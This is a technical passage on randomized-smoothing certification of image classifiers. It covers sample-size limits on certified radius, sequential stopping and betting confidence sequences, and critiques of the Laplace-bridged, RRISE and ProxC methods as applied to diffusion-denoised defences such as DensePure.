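### The largest radius that N copies can prove

Suppose that all N copies get the same label. If the true share is p, this happens with probability p^N. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p at which such a good result would have probability α, so p^N = α and the bound is α^(1/N). The largest radius that anyone can certify from N copies is therefore

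R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

With α = 0.001, the bound is roughly 1 − 6.9/N, so even when 1,000 copies agree, up to 0.7% of possible copies might still get a different label.

| N | Bound on p_A | R_max at σ = 0.25 | R_max at σ = 0.5 | R_max at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

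Each tenfold increase in N adds less to the largest radius that can be certified than the one before. Certifying a radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.25 would take about 218,000 noisy copies, all classified the same way. Voráček (2024) attributes the sharp drop at the end of many certified-accuracy curves to this limit on the radius in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*.

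For most images, the noisy copies don't all get the same label, and N matters less in these cases. The next table gives the certified radius at σ = 0.25 when the observed share of copies with the most common label equals the true share.

| Copies that agree | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 | p_A known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
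| 99% | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 99.9% | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.95 | no limit |

Going from 10,000 copies to 1,000 reduces the radius by 0.03 for the 90% image and by 0.18 for the unanimous image. Xiao and colleagues and Li and colleagues used different values of N on CIFAR-10, and their one-step results fit this pattern, differing more at ε = 0.75 and 1.0 than at smaller radii.

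A worse denoiser lowers p_A itself, so drawing more copies cannot make up for it. If it causes the classifier to mislabel an extra 5% of the copies, an image with 99% agreement drops to 94%, and its exact radius falls from 0.58 to 0.39. An image with 52% agreement drops to 47% and can no longer be certified at any radius.

A small N also prevents some images from being certified at small radii. To certify any radius at all, about 51.6% of the copies must agree when N = 10,000, 55% when N = 1,000 and 66% when N = 100. Part of this problem comes from the usual shortcut of setting p_B, the runner-up's share, to one minus the bound on p_A, which rules out every image with p_A below one half. Voráček also used the same copies to bound p_B separately, which raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61 on a CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 1.0.

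Voráček also gives a slightly better bound for a fixed N. The ordinary bound is too cautious because a count can take only N + 1 values, so the chance of failure is usually below α. He includes a random number W between 0 and 1 in the calculation, which brings the chance to exactly α. For a unanimous vote the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/N). With N = 10,000 and a typical W of 0.5, this raises the largest radius at σ = 0.25 only from 0.80 to 0.81. Because W is random, two runs with identical labels can return different radii.

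### Stopping when the answer is clear

Fixing N in advance wastes copies on easy images, because ten may be enough to show that an image can't be certified at the radius of interest. For other images, the result may still be undecided after 100,000 copies, and the defender can't run a second test because the first used up the permitted failure probability. Checking the ordinary bound after every copy and stopping once it looks good enough isn't valid, because each check adds another chance of issuing a false certificate by luck.

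Voráček uses a confidence sequence, which gives an interval for p_A after every copy. With probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain p_A. The defender picks a radius r, which requires p_A to be at least Φ(r/σ). Sampling stops when the whole interval lies above that threshold (certified) or below it (not certified).

He builds such sequences in two ways. The simpler one computes a Clopper–Pearson interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on, and gives the k-th check a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These add up to α however long the sampling goes on. (In the experiments the gaps grew by 10% at a time instead of doubling.)

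The other construction uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value p, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next copy will get the label, at odds that would be fair if p were the true share. After H hits in t copies, the gambler stakes a fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the money on another hit. If p is the true share, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At α = 0.001, the defender can therefore rule out p once the money reaches 1,000. The stakes don't depend on p, so one record of the bets covers all candidates.

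The table shows how many unanimous copies it takes to certify a radius, first for a defender who knew the right N beforehand and then for the betting method.

| Radius | At σ = 0.25 | N fixed in advance | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.25 | 40 | about 55 |
| 2σ | 0.5 | 301 | about 460 |
| 3σ | 0.75 | 5,114 | about 8,900 |

Images need even fewer copies when the share that gets the label is far below the threshold. A radius of 2σ requires a share of 97.7%, and if only half the copies get the label, the betting method rejects that radius after about seven copies. Images close to the threshold need the most copies. An image whose true share is 98% would take around 70,000 to settle. In practice the defender has to set a maximum number of copies and decline to certify any image still undecided at that point, which doesn't affect the guarantee.

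Voráček tested both methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 with a Wide-ResNet trained on noise. He compared them with a 2022 method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries 100, then 1,000, then 10,000 and finally 120,000 copies and gives each attempt a quarter of α. The table gives the average number of copies per image.

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.25 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed attempts (2022) | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
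| Checks at growing intervals | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

Betting needs about 45 to 190 times fewer copies than the customary 100,000, but the saving depends on the classifier. When Voráček retrained the network and repeated the test, betting needed 2,206 copies at r = 0.5, four times as many as before.

These savings apply to a yes-or-no answer at one radius. A defender who wants to know the radius itself has to keep sampling until the interval for p_A is narrow, which removes most of the savings. On the same kind of network, narrowing the interval to a width of 0.03 took about 21,000 copies, and a width of 0.01 took about 200,000.

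The defender can also choose N separately for each image. A pilot batch gives a rough estimate of p_A, and a rule then picks an N that should reduce the radius only slightly. Park and colleagues tested a version of this with a pilot of 100 copies and a maximum of 10,000. On CIFAR-10 it used 5,883 copies on average when the target loss of radius was 1%, and 2,373 when it was 5%. The certificate keeps its full guarantee if the defender leaves the pilot copies out of the final count. Park and colleagues also tested an early-stopping rule, which used 7,281 and 2,758 copies at the same two targets. Its guarantee isn't strictly valid, because it finishes with an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound, which assumes that N was fixed in advance, but a confidence sequence would fix this.

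Neither Voráček nor Park and colleagues used a diffusion denoiser, but their methods are statistically compatible with one because they use only a series of labels. The guarantee still holds as long as every copy gets fresh noise and fresh seeds, and the saving remains if few images are close to the threshold. With DensePure on ImageNet, 460 copies that all receive the same label would take 184,000 network evaluations instead of 4 million, or about 2.8 hours on an A6000 instead of 61. The 100 copies used to choose the label would add another 37 minutes. Voráček mixed copies of different undecided images to keep the GPU's batches full.

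### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Three methods from 2026 go further and replace most of the sampling with a calculation or a learned prediction. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, try to calculate how the noise affects the classifier without running it on noisy copies:

1. Run the classifier once on the clean image, and compute how its internal features change with each pixel.
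2. Treat the network as linear around that image. Gaussian noise on the pixels then becomes Gaussian noise on the class scores, with a mean and covariance that a formula provides. The covariance also includes some uncertainty about the weights of the last layer.
3. Replace this Gaussian with a similar Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. This replacement is the "Laplace bridge".
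4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class comes first, and convert the count into a radius in the usual way.

The samples in step 4 are short lists of numbers, so they take almost no time to compute. Certifying an image took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8 seconds on CIFAR-10, and 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds, which is 494 times faster.

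The guarantee is only approximate, because the smoothing theorem requires a bound on p_A for the real classifier, and the confidence bound in step 4 covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one it replaces when the covariance of the scores is small, but they don't bound the error from treating the network as linear.

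Their results suggest this error is very large. At σ = 0.5, they report the following certified accuracy, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without noise.

| Method | ε = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing, 100,000 copies | 8.4 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 85.4 | 83.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 |

A radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5 requires at least 97.7% of the noisy copies to get the same label, and direct sampling found no correctly labelled image for which this could be shown. Lin and colleagues present the second row as stronger robustness, but if both rows use the same network, their method has certified three quarters of the images at a radius the smoothed classifier doesn't achieve. The linear approximation is probably the cause. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 28, and there is little reason to expect a deep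 network to be linear over that range.

Lin and colleagues didn't test a diffusion denoiser. The saving would apply to one only if the denoiser and classifier together were nearly linear across all the noisy copies, and the method had a proven bound on the remaining error. The calculation is also centred on the clean image, whereas a diffusion model at timestep t is trained to take a noisy one. The method suits DensePure even less, because a vote over labels has no useful derivative.

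### RRISE

Park and colleagues propose RRISE, which trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the result of the sampling. For every training image, they label up to 10,000 noisy copies with the base classifier and record the share assigned to each class. The surrogate learns to output these shares from the clean image alone. It starts as a copy of the base classifier, and they train only its last part further.

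The surrogate's top share, q_A, may be too high, so Park and colleagues subtract a safety margin δ. To calibrate δ, they run ordinary sampling on held-out images and choose a value that makes q_A − δ a valid lower bound for all but a chosen fraction of them. The radius for a new image is then σΦ⁻¹(q_A − δ), which requires one pass through the surrogate instead of 10,000 through the base classifier.

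Preparing the training data takes about 500 million passes on CIFAR-10. RRISE uses less total computation than ordinary smoothing only after about 50,000 certified images, or about 200,000 compared with one of the adaptive methods above.

The guarantee holds on average over inputs. In the main comparison the permitted failure rate is 25%, so the radius may be too large for as many as one image in four. Stricter rates require a larger δ, and because q_A can't exceed 1, δ limits the radius much as N does. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the margins they report give these limits:

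| Permitted failure rate | δ | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.06 |

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes, δ at the 1% rate is 0.76 and 0.66. No image can then get a certificate, because q_A − δ is below one half. Yet the reported certified accuracy at radius zero is the same at all four failure rates (33.9% and 27.4%), so that column apparently counts correct labels whether or not the image has a certificate. The headline result, that RRISE stays within 0.84 points of ordinary smoothing, uses the same measure, so it is weak evidence of how many images keep their certificates.

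The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Attacked images don't, and the surrogate is an ordinary network, so an attacker could push it towards a confident wrong answer.

Park and colleagues used no diffusion denoiser either. A surrogate could learn just as well from a diffusion defence's labels, but it would have to predict p_A very accurately from the clean image. Certifying ε = 0.5 at σ = 0.25 requires δ to be at most 0.023. The training data would be a bigger obstacle. At the A6000 speed, labelling 10,000 copies of each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would take about 21 GPU-years with one-step denoising and more than 8,000 with DensePure.

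### ProxC

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, run the full certificate only on a calibration set of 200 to 500 unlabelled images. Their method, ProxC, then approves a new input at radius r if the classifier's score for the predicted label on a single noisy copy is above a threshold. They set it so that calibration images that failed the full certificate rarely pass.

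The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of inputs will be approved even though an attack has changed their label. Unlike RRISE's guarantee, it covers attacked inputs, but it doesn't apply to any particular image or class. To allow for attacks, the threshold has to meet a stricter target of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ) on clean images. At σ = 0.5, this is 1.6% for r = 0.25, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. The calibration rule always counts one extra error for safety, so with 500 images the measured rate can't go below 0.2%. That is above the target for r = 0.75, so the basic method can't approve anything there.

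With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ordinary smoothing took 2,000 passes per image and ProxC took 51, 50 of them to choose the label. Certified accuracy at ε = 0.14 fell from 56.1% with ordinary smoothing to 48.5% with ProxC. A second version runs the full certificate whenever the quick test rejects an input. It approves about as many inputs as ordinary smoothing but needs 829 passes on average, only 2.4 times fewer.

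ProxC is the only one of the three methods that its developers tested with a diffusion denoiser. They put the denoiser in front of a BEiT classifier, as Carlini and colleagues had, and certified ImageNet images at σ = 0.5. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. ProxC's figures carry the weaker guarantee.

| Method | ε = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing, N = 10,000 | 59.4 | 55.2 | 51.6 | 48.2 |
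| ProxC | 59.6 | 47.0 | 34.0 | – |

The loss grows from 8 points at ε = 0.25 to 18 at ε = 0.5. Zargarbashi and colleagues reduced it by labelling up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image, a one-time step. At ε = 0.5, this raised the share of inputs approved (whether or not the label was right) from 38% to 50%, compared with 68% for ordinary smoothing. It also made certification possible at ε = 0.75, where 39% of inputs were approved, compared with 60% for ordinary smoothing.

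The experiments didn't combine ProxC with DensePure. The 50 noisy copies used to choose the label would still take 20,000 evaluations for each image, or about 18 minutes on an A6000, and certifying 200 calibration images with N = 10,000 would take 1.4 GPU-years. The saving would also depend on how well a single noisy copy predicts whether the full vote is stable.

### Cutting N or cutting K × b

For DensePure on ImageNet, reducing N from 10,000 to 1,000 cuts the total from 4 million evaluations to 400,000. Reducing K × b from 400 to 40, for instance with 20 votes of two steps or four votes of ten, saves the same number.

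With N = 1,000, the largest radii can no longer be certified. At σ = 1.0 the limit is 2.46, so DensePure's 25.8% certified accuracy at ε = 3.0 falls to zero. At σ = 0.5 the limit is 1.23, so certifying ε = 1.5 requires σ = 1.0, where even with 10,000 copies DensePure reached only 50.0%, compared with 54.6% at σ = 0.5. A radius of twice σ, such as ε = 1.0 at σ = 0.5, can still be certified, but about 99.1% of the copies must agree instead of 98.2%. Only images with agreement between those two figures are likely to be lost. At radii well below twice σ, the smaller N makes little difference.

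Reducing K × b can lower certified accuracy at every radius, because it changes the labels given to the noisy copies. Nobody has published DensePure's ImageNet results for 40 evaluations per copy with N = 10,000, but one-step denoising suggests how large the loss could be. At σ = 0.5, it was 3.0 points behind the full method at radius zero and 7.2 points behind at ε = 1.0, and a few random votes can do even worse. At ε = 3.0, one-step denoising still certified 19.0% of the images.

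For radii up to about twice σ, using fewer copies probably does less harm than cutting steps or votes. A defender who needs a radius of three times σ has to keep N near 10,000 and cut steps or votes instead. At the smaller radii, stopping early is better than fixing N at 1,000, since most images would need even fewer copies and the difficult ones could have more. Stopping early helps much less at three times σ, where the betting method needs about 8,900 copies even if they all agree.
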